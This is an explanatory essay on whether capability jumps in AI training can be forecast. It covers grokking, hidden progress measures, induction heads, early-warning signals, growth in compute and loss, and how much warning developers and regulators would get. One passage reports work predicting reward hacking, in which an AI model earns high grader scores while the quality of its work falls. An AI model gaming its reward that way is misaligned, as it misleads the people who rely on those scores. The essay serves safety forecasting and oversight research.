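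There are 55 addition problems using pairs of numbers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set starts to force even spacing when it includes about 40% of them, or 22, and the networks they trained showed a threshold at about the same place. Ten numbers are too few to show a strict phase transition, but Bi and colleagues tested modular addition with increasingly large moduli and found a similar critical fraction of 42%.

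The same theory estimates how long the positions take to become evenly spaced:

steps ≈ 1/(λη)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and λ measures how strongly the training sums pull the positions into line. Below the critical fraction, λ is usually zero, so the network never generalises. Just above it, λ is small, so generalising takes many steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, it takes 10,000 steps if λ is 0.1 and 100,000 if λ is 0.01. In real networks, the number of steps fell as the data increased, as predicted, but the theory did not match the actual numbers. λ also depends on which sums are in the training set, so a network may need a different number of steps with another set of the same size.

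The amount of data therefore determines whether the jump happens, and the number of training steps determines when. Someone who knows that the critical fraction is 40% and trains on 42% can expect the model to generalise eventually, but the timing is hardest to predict this close to the threshold. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes the same difficulty in a solvable model. At its critical point, the memorising and generalising solutions exchange stability. Close to that point, training can stay near the wrong solution for an arbitrarily long time. During that time, accuracy on new examples looks the same as in a run that will never generalise.

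Training settings also affect when a jump happens. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

A theory based on simple linear networks makes the date even more sensitive. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the network is stuck in a metastable state, like superheated water, until random differences between training batches push it out. The predicted waiting time τ follows:

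ln τ ∝ B/η

B is the batch size. Taken literally, doubling the batch size would square the waiting time, turning 1,000 steps into 1 million.

In that account, grokking is a first-order transition. But *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) presents a model in which the transition is continuous and its critical training size can also be calculated. The type of transition affects which warning signs a forecaster can expect, and it may differ between tasks.

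### Hidden progress before a visible jump

If theory cannot predict when a jump will happen, a developer could look for something inside the network that changes before the score does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such a change by working out how a small transformer had learned addition modulo 113.

The network turns addition into rotation. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 means turning the hand by 10/12 of a circle and then by another 5/12, which leaves it pointing at 3. The transformer does this at five different speeds. For each speed k, it scores a possible answer c to the sum a + b by:

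cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is largest when c is the correct answer. Adding the five scores makes the correct answer stand out from its neighbours.

Nanda and colleagues then measured excluded loss at the saved checkpoints. This is the loss on the training examples after removing the five rotation signals from the output. Removing these signals raises the loss only slightly while the network relies on memory, so a rise in excluded loss shows that the network has begun to use rotation. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single training step.

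| Epochs | What the network was doing | Excluded loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorising the training examples | Fell | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Building the rotation method | Rose | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Discarding the memorised answers | Levelled off | Dropped suddenly |

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the jump, which is more than half of the time the whole process took. But calculating it required knowing which five speeds the finished network used, so someone watching the run live would not have known which signals to remove. The sum of the squared weights also fell during the middle period, and anyone could have measured that, but it does not show what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues write that they lacked a general notion of criticality that would let them predict when the jump would happen.

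*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) presents a measure that does not require a finished network. The network's task was to learn a parity, which means predicting whether three particular bits in a string of, say, 50 random bits contain an odd number of 1s. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50, and a guess that identifies only two of the three bits predicts the label no better than a coin toss. The error rate therefore stays near 50% for most of training and then drops abruptly.

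Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes gradual progress during this plateau. The average adjustment to each weight carries a faint signal about which bits matter, and training gradually amplifies it. A random search would give no warning of the jump. Based on this theory, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily while the error stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the networks trained on noise. For an idealised network, they proved that the plateau's share of training time approaches 100% as the input gets longer.

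Their measure still did not predict when the jump would happen. The number of training steps needed for success depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. It grew as a power of the input length on short inputs, but faster on longer ones. A forecaster who extrapolated from the short inputs would have expected success too early.

### Induction heads

The best-known jump during language model training involves induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If a passage has mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model then reads "the Durs", an induction head attends to what followed "Durs" the first time and makes "leys" more probable. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers during training to see when these heads form.

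"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the later token better. The difference was less than 0.15 before about 2.5 billion training tokens and about 0.4 after 5 billion. Induction heads formed and the overall loss showed a small bump in that same window.

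This is evidence about the cause of the jump, but it gives no advance warning. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each of their large models, so they could have missed a sign that appeared shortly before the jump. In those models, the window came roughly 1–2% of the way through training. Du and colleagues' first checkpoint, at about 43 billion tokens, would have come long after such a window ended.

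Closer study has not yet found an advance warning in the induction heads themselves. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked how much more attention each head paid to the correct earlier label than to the incorrect one, and this measure rose as the loss fell. Howe's small transformers did show a warning, but in a different component. In both cases, researchers knew which components to look for because others had already worked out the mechanism in small models.

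Knowing the mechanism behind a jump can also help predict how changes to the model or its training will affect its timing. When Olsson and colleagues altered their transformers to make induction heads easier to form, in-context learning appeared earlier in models with two or more layers. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore make the head take four times as long to form. As with Lubana and colleagues' percolation result, a forecaster needs to have seen one jump before using this rule to predict when another will happen.

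### Warning signs near an unknown critical point

Physicists who don't know where a critical point lies can look for general signs that a system is approaching one. Suppose x is a small displacement from a system's resting state, k is the strength of the pull back towards that state, and random disturbances have strength σ:

dx/dt = −kx + random disturbances

The displacement fades in a time of about 1/k, and x fluctuates with variance σ²/(2k). k falls to zero at many critical points. If k drops from 1 to 0.1, the system takes ten times as long to recover from a disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down, and the variance of x also rises tenfold.

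*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) estimates where a change will come by fitting a curve to the rising variance and finding the value of the control parameter at which that curve would become infinite. In all 100 simulations of a system with two stable states, the method raised an alarm before the tipping point. In one simulation, it raised the alarm at a control value of 2.70 and predicted a jump at 3.19, when the true tipping point was 3.08. Other predictions were further off, and those made at the earliest alarms placed the jump much too soon.

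Susceptibility, which measures how strongly a system responds to a small push, can also grow near a critical point. In percolation it equals the average size of the finite cluster containing a randomly chosen site. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, calculated it for a random network in which every node has three neighbours and stays in place with probability p. Below the critical point the formula is:

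χ = p + 3p²/(1 − 2p)

| Share of nodes in place (p) | Share of nodes in the giant cluster | Susceptibility (χ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 36.5 |

The order parameter, the share of nodes in the giant cluster, gives no warning of the transition, but the susceptibility, χ, does. It becomes infinite at the critical point, so 1/χ falls to zero there. A straight line through the values of 1/χ at p = 0.40 and 0.45 reaches zero at p = 0.488, close to the true critical point of 0.5. Someone could therefore estimate where this transition occurs without crossing it or knowing the formula.

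### Jumps that give no such sign

The method can fail badly when the order parameter jumps. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev also studied a version of the network in which some nodes depend on a partner elsewhere and fail if that partner is not in the giant cluster. When half the nodes have such a partner, their equations give a transition at p ≈ 0.839, where the giant cluster goes from nothing to about 51% of the network. Just before that, the susceptibility is only about 3.7. Applying the same straight-line method at p = 0.70 and 0.80 would predict a transition at 0.93, well after the actual jump.

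As p falls, the susceptibility does grow without limit just before the giant cluster collapses. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev found the same one-sided pattern in k-cores, groups in which every node has at least k neighbours within the group. When no such group exists yet, the relevant susceptibility is zero. These transitions therefore give warning before a structure disappears, but not before one forms. A model gaining a new ability would correspond to a structure forming.

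First-order transitions may give no warning, because k can stay well above zero until a random disturbance pushes the system out of its metastable state. If no such disturbance comes and conditions keep changing, the old state eventually loses its stability, and k approaches zero as this happens. Masuda's simulated jumps were of this kind. Even then, the variance gives a later warning than it does near a typical continuous transition. It grows in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the remaining distance to the tipping point, so it doubles only after the system has covered three-quarters of that distance, rather than half. A strong enough disturbance can still trigger the jump before the calculated tipping point.

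### False alarms

Variance can rise even when no critical point is near. In the formula σ²/(2k), multiplying the noise σ by about 3.2 raises the variance as much as dividing the recovery rate k by ten. Masuda shows that a process with gradually increasing noise and no approaching transition can produce an almost perfect upward trend. His method therefore raises an alarm only if an accelerating curve fits much better than a straight line three times in a row. Measuring the recovery time as well would help distinguish the two causes, because stronger noise does not slow recovery.

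Measures designed for neural networks have the same problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracks the curvature of the loss landscape, the surface given by the loss at every setting of the weights. The curvature measure changed hundreds to tens of thousands of training steps before accuracy did. But it also rose on tasks where the networks never generalised, and in runs without regularisation such as weight decay, which encourages generalisation. The measure could therefore be used to detect that a network was reorganising, but not to predict whether it would gain a new ability.

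False alarms are a bigger problem when jumps are rare. Suppose a developer checks a run at regular intervals, and a dangerous jump follows one check in 20. If a sign appears before 90% of jumps but also at 30% of the other checks, a jump would follow the sign only about 14% of the time. The developer could still use the sign to decide when to run more expensive tests, since an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed jump, but it would be weak grounds for stopping the run.

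### Applying the physicists' signs to training

Masuda's method assumes that the system settles at each value of a slowly changing control parameter, and he took 100 measurements at each value in his simulations. The weights in a training run never settle in this way, and developers often change the learning rate on a schedule, which alters the size of the random fluctuations. A rise or fall in variance could therefore come from the schedule alone.

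Comparing separate runs avoids part of this difficulty, and the variation between Bi and colleagues' runs behaved like a susceptibility. But their method requires dozens of runs and locates the critical amount of data, not the step at which a particular run will jump.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) instead looks for a susceptibility during training, measured as the average size of "avalanches", or adjustments that spread through the network. If avalanches around the time of grokking are larger on average in larger networks, that would be evidence of critical behaviour. To serve as a warning, the average size would also have to grow before the jump and stay low in runs without a jump.

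### Evidence from language models

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) looked for a transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The study tracked the length of the words the model produced, how many were real words, and how the word counts were distributed. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, when random fragments gave way to recognisable words, but the ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual.

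This suggests that developers should monitor more than loss, but the measures changed at the same time as the new behaviour appeared, not before it. All-or-nothing scoring could also explain part of the jump, since a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which an internal change preceded an improvement in performance. In models trained to fill in missing words, attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing that structure delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, and the models' factual knowledge then improved rapidly. These results show that warning time can exist in language models as well as in models trained on modular arithmetic. The numbers from grokking experiments may not carry over, though, because pretraining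 uses far more data, far fewer passes through it and different amounts of weight decay.

Researchers have also tried the local learning coefficient, which doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. It describes how flat the loss landscape is around a model's current weights, and its changes coincide with several known stages of transformer training. Barez and colleagues note that researchers matched these changes to the stages only afterwards, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

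The closest thing to a practical warning comes from post-training, where a statistical model described by Barez and colleagues predicts reward hacking, in which an AI model finds ways to earn high scores while the quality of its work falls. The statistical model uses signs such as growing uncertainty in the automatic grader and less varied outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rank the first as riskier about 82% of the time. However, this prediction concerns how an AI model behaves under a particular reward, not whether it will gain a new ability.

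None of these studies shows slower recovery, rising variance or growing susceptibility ahead of a capability jump in a language model. The early signals they do report come from particular internal structures, which researchers mostly identified after training had finished. To test a warning sign properly, researchers would have to choose the measure and the alarm threshold before a run began, then count missed jumps and false alarms.

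## Converting a critical point into warning time

If the first four premises hold and a forecaster knows exactly where a dangerous ability will appear, premise 5 depends on how far today's models are from that point and how quickly developers are closing the gap. Researchers have measured that speed for compute and loss, but the size of the gap must be assumed because nobody has located the critical point of a dangerous ability. A fourfold gap in compute is a natural choice because Snell and colleagues could forecast a jump about that far ahead, and a tenfold gap is more optimistic.

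### Compute

If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years until it reaches the critical compute C_c is:

t = ln(C_c/C_now) / ln g

C_now is the compute of the largest run today. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that g has been 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

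With g = 5, a fourfold gap lasts ln 4/ln 5 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months, and a tenfold gap lasts about 17 months. Warning time grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so even a hundredfold gap would give less than three years of warning.

Outsiders often learn C_now late. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and came out in July 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing on trend, they were nearly ten times as large by December 2026. A forecaster who then measured a tenfold gap between Grok 4 and the critical point would expect 17 months of warning, but almost none would be left.

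Growth could also slow. Part of it comes from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. It estimates that the trend will reach this limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, g would fall to about 5/1.4 = 3.6, and a fourfold gap would last 13 months.

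Chip supply also limits how fast training runs can grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by about 2.5 times a year, much more slowly than the largest training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI expects that the top developers may hold a much larger share of all AI compute within a few years. Their growth would then depend more closely on total chip production. At 2.5 times a year, a fourfold gap would take 18 months to close and a tenfold gap 30 months.

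The companies' budgets show little sign of such a slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so their computing power should be growing roughly sixfold and 4.5-fold. But these budgets also pay for serving customers, so the largest training runs may grow at a different rate.

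### Effective compute

Better training methods shorten the warning. If the critical point stays fixed in effective compute, the g in the formula becomes compute growth multiplied by efficiency growth. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, with an interval of two to six times. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so a fourfold gap closes in six months and a tenfold gap in ten.

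Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower gains by a different method. They combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

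With that figure, a fourfold gap lasts about seven months, only a month longer than with Epoch AI's. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total. Methods that save little compute at that size may save much more at the frontier. Their runs also used only public recipes and data.

Both estimates describe the past, and progress may have sped up since. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If ln g doubled, every warning time would halve, and the fourfold gap would last three months.

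The speed-up was hard to forecast. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. So people who study the pace of AI progress full time can be badly wrong about g within three months, which is a serious problem for a six-month warning.

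### Training data

The same formula works for data, with training tokens in place of operations. The growth rate depends on how developers divide their compute. If they split it evenly between larger models and more text, five times the compute means √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens. A fourfold gap in tokens would then take 21 months to close, and a tenfold gap 34 months.

The only reason the times are twice as long as for compute is that the same multiple of tokens is a larger gap in compute. When developers split additional compute evenly between parameters and tokens, a run on four times as many tokens also has four times as many parameters, so it uses 16 times the compute. If developers put all their additional compute into text instead, tokens would grow fivefold a year and the times would be the same as for compute.

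A single large run can pass a token threshold early in training. Suppose the critical amount for an ability is 20 trillion tokens, no earlier model has trained on more than 15 trillion, and a developer begins a 90-day run on 60 trillion. The new model passes the threshold on day 30. It might gain the ability sooner, since a larger model usually needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

Patel and Han's results also suggest that a token threshold goes out of date quickly. Most of the efficiency gains they found came from better text, so a model may learn much more from a trillion tokens of 2025 text than from a trillion tokens of 2019 text.

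### Steps and jumps within a run

Once a run has started, the warning time is the number of steps left until the jump multiplied by the time per step:

t = (S_c − S_now) × time per step

Du and colleagues' training run for a 6-billion-parameter model took about two seconds per step, so a jump 10,000 steps away would have arrived in about five and a half hours. If a frontier model's run lasts 90 days and a monitor shows, with 10% of the run left, that a jump will come at the end, the developer has nine days of warning.

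LessWrong user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. The last 10% of a four-month run would take 12 days. In Howe's small transformers, the warning came about 15% of a run ahead. The same proportion of a 90-day frontier run would be 13 or 14 days, but nobody has shown that it holds for frontier models.

The formula for compute treats progress as a smooth series of ever larger runs, but each developer trains only a few large models, and each can have several times the compute of the one before. Compute accumulates steadily during a run, so a run that lasts T days and uses C_run operations in total reaches the critical compute on day:

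T × C_c/C_run

Suppose the critical point lies at four times the compute of a developer's last model, and the next model will use ten times as much in 90 days. The new model then crosses the critical point on day 36. The best finished model used only a quarter of the critical compute, so the only systems close to the critical point are checkpoints of the new model, which someone has to test while training continues. The crossing might come somewhat later, because a very large model partway through training uses compute less efficiently than a smaller model trained to the end.

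Smaller steps between models would help, but developers rarely take them. From public information, gw infers that five or six months separated two of OpenAI's base models in 2026. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about 3.5-fold in that time, so a fourfold gap is little more than one generation of models.

### Loss

When a critical point is a value of the loss, the warning time is the remaining drop divided by r, the yearly rate at which loss falls:

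t = (L_now − L_c) / r

Pachocki linked strong mathematics to a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's scale, and he expects further transformative abilities in a range whose upper end is 0.70. At the old rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, 0.022 a year, the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, it would take 4.6 months, counted from when OpenAI first trained a model to 0.76, before the public heard about it.

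Applying the old rate to the end of 2025 shows how badly such a calculation can fail. OpenAI's models then had losses of about 0.90, close to GPT-4's. A forecaster who knew that strong mathematics would appear at a loss of 0.76, and who used the rate of the previous three years, would have expected it to take more than six years. It took less than one, so the forecast would have been off by over five years even with the correct critical point.

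The new rate is uncertain too. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. With the old rate held at 0.022, the same drop would take between 3.3 and 8.2 months. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data.

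Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, the steep fall is partly catch-up, and a longer average may be a better guide. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year.

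Loss could fall even faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI systems may help bring about a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. A forecaster who relied on a long-term average would then again expect the jump too late.

Abilities may not have sped up as much as the fall in loss. Techkoll reports that two measures of overall capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index, show no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, which can raise their scores while the loss hardly changes. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the warning time for an ability that appears at a fixed score 10 points above today's best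 would be about eight and a half months, and it would not have shortened suddenly in February 2026.

Loss falls much faster within a single run than from one model to the next. Suppose a 90-day run ends at a loss of 0.70, of which 0.20 is due to limited training data. If that part shrinks as D^(−0.28), where D is the number of tokens processed, loss reaches 0.76 on about day 35 and falls the remaining 0.06 over the next 55 days. If parameter updates get smaller towards the end of the run, more of the drop would happen in the final weeks.

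### How an error in the critical value becomes an error in time

So far the critical point has been exact. In practice a forecaster would have an estimate, and scaling laws turn a small error in loss into a large error in compute. If loss follows L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), a small change in the logarithm of compute changes the loss by:

δL = −α(L − L∞) × δ ln C

Rearranging this and ignoring the sign gives the error in compute:

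δ ln C = δL / (α(L − L∞))

The term L − L∞ is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove. With illustrative values of α = 0.05 and a reducible loss of 1, an error of 0.05 in the critical loss gives δ ln C = 1, so the estimated critical compute could be too high or too low by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Dividing δ ln C by ln g converts this into an error in warning time. The examples use growth of five times a year:

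| Error in critical loss | Reducible loss | Factor of error in compute | Error in warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 months |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.5 months |
| 0.10 | 1 | 7.4 | 15 months |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | about 28 | 25 months |

For a fourfold gap, an error of 0.05 means that a predicted warning of 10 months could really be anywhere from 3 to 18 months. An error of 0.10, which Snell and colleagues counted as a success in their tests, is larger than the gap. With that error, the largest model might already have passed the critical point, or models might not reach it for another two years.

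The last row is closer to OpenAI's situation. OpenAI's total loss is about 0.76, so the reducible part must be smaller, and the same absolute error matters more. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the value of either constant, but a reducible loss of 0.3 gives a useful comparison. With α = 0.05, fivefold yearly growth in compute would lower it by about 0.024 in the first year, close to the old rate of 0.022 that Cotra and colleagues measured.

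It is far below the later rate of 0.156, which would require effective compute to grow more than 30,000-fold in a year if the constants stayed the same. Either the constants are wrong or something outside the simple scaling law changed, such as the training mixture including more code like OpenAI's test text. A forecaster who uses an old scaling law to convert a critical loss into compute can therefore get a very different date from one who extrapolates the recent fall in loss, even if both start from the same critical value.

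For a critical point in compute, errors in the growth rate matter less than errors in the critical point itself. Changing g from 4 to 6 shortens a fourfold gap from 12 months to 9, while a 2.7-fold error in the critical point shifts the date by seven and a half months in either direction. For a critical point in loss, the rate was the larger problem in 2026.

### The cases side by side

The size of the gap is assumed throughout. The bracketed ranges combine the ends of Epoch AI's intervals for compute and efficiency, and exclude any error in the critical point.

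| Index variable | Assumed gap | Speed | Basis for the speed | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 times | 5 times a year | Measured | 10 months (9–12) |
| Compute | 10 times | 5 times a year | Measured | 17 months (15–20) |
| Effective compute | 4 times | 15 times a year | Compute measured, efficiency estimated | 6 months (5–8) |
| Effective compute | 10 times | 15 times a year | Compute measured, efficiency estimated | 10 months (8–13) |
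| Tokens | 4 times | 2.2 times a year | Assumed from an even split | 21 months |
| Tokens | 10 times | 2.2 times a year | Assumed from an even split | 34 months |
| Steps | Last 10% of a run | 90-day run | Assumed | 9 days |
| Compute within one run | 4 times the last model | 10 times the last model in 90 days | Assumed | 36 days from the start |
| Loss | 0.76 to 0.70 | 0.022 a year | Measured, 2022 to early 2026 | 2.7 years |
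| Loss | 0.76 to 0.70 | 0.156 a year | Measured, since February 2026 | 4.6 months |

### The time people need to act

AI companies have already had to decide how often to test for dangerous abilities as their models grow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year required them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. The companies have revised these documents since, but the intervals are still useful for comparison. In calendar time they come to:

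| Increase in effective compute | At 15 times a year | At twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 4 times | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 6 times | 7.9 months | 4.0 months |

If a dangerous ability is a fourfold increase in effective compute away, a developer who tests only at fourfold intervals could cover that whole distance between two tests. To address this, Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at least every three months, to catch gains from post-training and tools, and called for a safety buffer of about sixfold in effective compute. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still that far short of the dangerous ability. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model that improved steadily should have triggered the warning in time.

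A sixfold buffer would cover a predicted critical point that is off by a factor of 2.7, but not one that is off by a factor of 7.4. Developers could use a forecast without trusting its exact value by starting frequent tests well before the predicted point.

Within a training run, the intervals are only days long. If a new model uses ten times its predecessor's effective compute in 90 days, tests at every doubling fall on days 18, 36 and 72. A warning of nine days might be enough to pause the run, restrict access to the checkpoints and repeat the most important tests, but it would hardly be enough to design and test a new safeguard. A warning of 6 to 10 months gives a company a realistic chance to do that if it starts at once.

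Governments need longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect more than four years later, in August 2025. None of the cases above gives that much warning, so a government would have to pass the law before anyone knew the critical point and leave regulators to fill in the details.

The Act partly does this with a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk, which brings additional duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes, without repeating the full legislative process.

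Compute thresholds such as 10²⁵ operations are useful for identifying the developers who should be testing and reporting, but they aren't estimates of where any particular ability appears, so crossing one can't be used to date a jump. If a run the size of Grok 4's lasted 100 days, it would pass 10²⁵ operations on day 2 and 10²⁶, the figure in California's 2025 frontier AI law, on day 20.

The same number of training operations also produces more capable models over time. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a two-year-old model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the Act's threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that frontier AI laws largely assume that more advanced abilities come from larger-scale pretraining, while companies were turning to methods such as reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's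 loss has since fallen steeply, so pretraining did not stall as Caputo thought it might, but companies can still use those other methods to improve their models.

One practical advantage of compute over loss is that its growth requires construction. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest one known in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If each H100 equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day run could use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations at Colossus 2 and 1.2 × 10²⁸ at Hyperion.

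A regulator given a critical point of 10²⁸ operations could therefore watch for data centres large enough to reach it, a year or more before the training run began. This works only if better algorithms don't bring the critical point within reach of an existing site, and developers don't combine several sites or train for longer.

### A published critical point as a target

A forecast meant to help people prepare for a capability jump could also make it happen sooner. Many dangerous abilities are also valuable. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps companies fix their products, and one that automates AI research could put its developer far ahead of competitors. Normally, a company considering a much larger training run risks gaining nothing new from the extra compute. If someone published the critical point of a valuable ability, the company would know roughly how much compute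 to buy.

If competition raised growth in compute from five to ten times a year, a fourfold gap would give 7 months of warning instead of 10. A developer might also close the gap without more chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A company that uses a tenth of its research and development compute on its largest run could cover a fourfold gap by raising that share to 40%. The warning would then shrink to the time it takes to prepare and complete one run.

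Companies already treat facts about their progress as useful to competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. A reliable critical point would probably be at least as sensitive as this information.

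The danger of publishing a critical point depends on the quantity it is measured in. If it is measured in compute, a developer can work out how much to buy, but if it is measured in loss, the developer has only a target, and reaching it may take research they haven't done. Publication would also change little for companies that already expect larger models to gain the ability, or that have made the same forecast privately. In that case, secrecy would mainly deprive governments, outside researchers and the public of the warning. Pachocki concluded that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the drawbacks of disclosure.

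Anthropic would not let METR publish some of the evidence it saw for its assessment, but METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A developer could make a similar compromise by showing a critical point and the data behind it to independent evaluators and regulators, who could then say publicly that tests or safeguards were due without revealing the number.

Using the critical point to set a limit on pretraining could also shorten the warning time once the limit is lifted. As Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's concerns, companies held back by such a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year while the limit held models at a quarter of the critical point, lifting the limit after one year would let a developer start a 90-day run that crossed the critical point on day 24. Safeguards would have to be ready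 before anyone lifted the limit, because developers would have needed six months to close the same gap without it.
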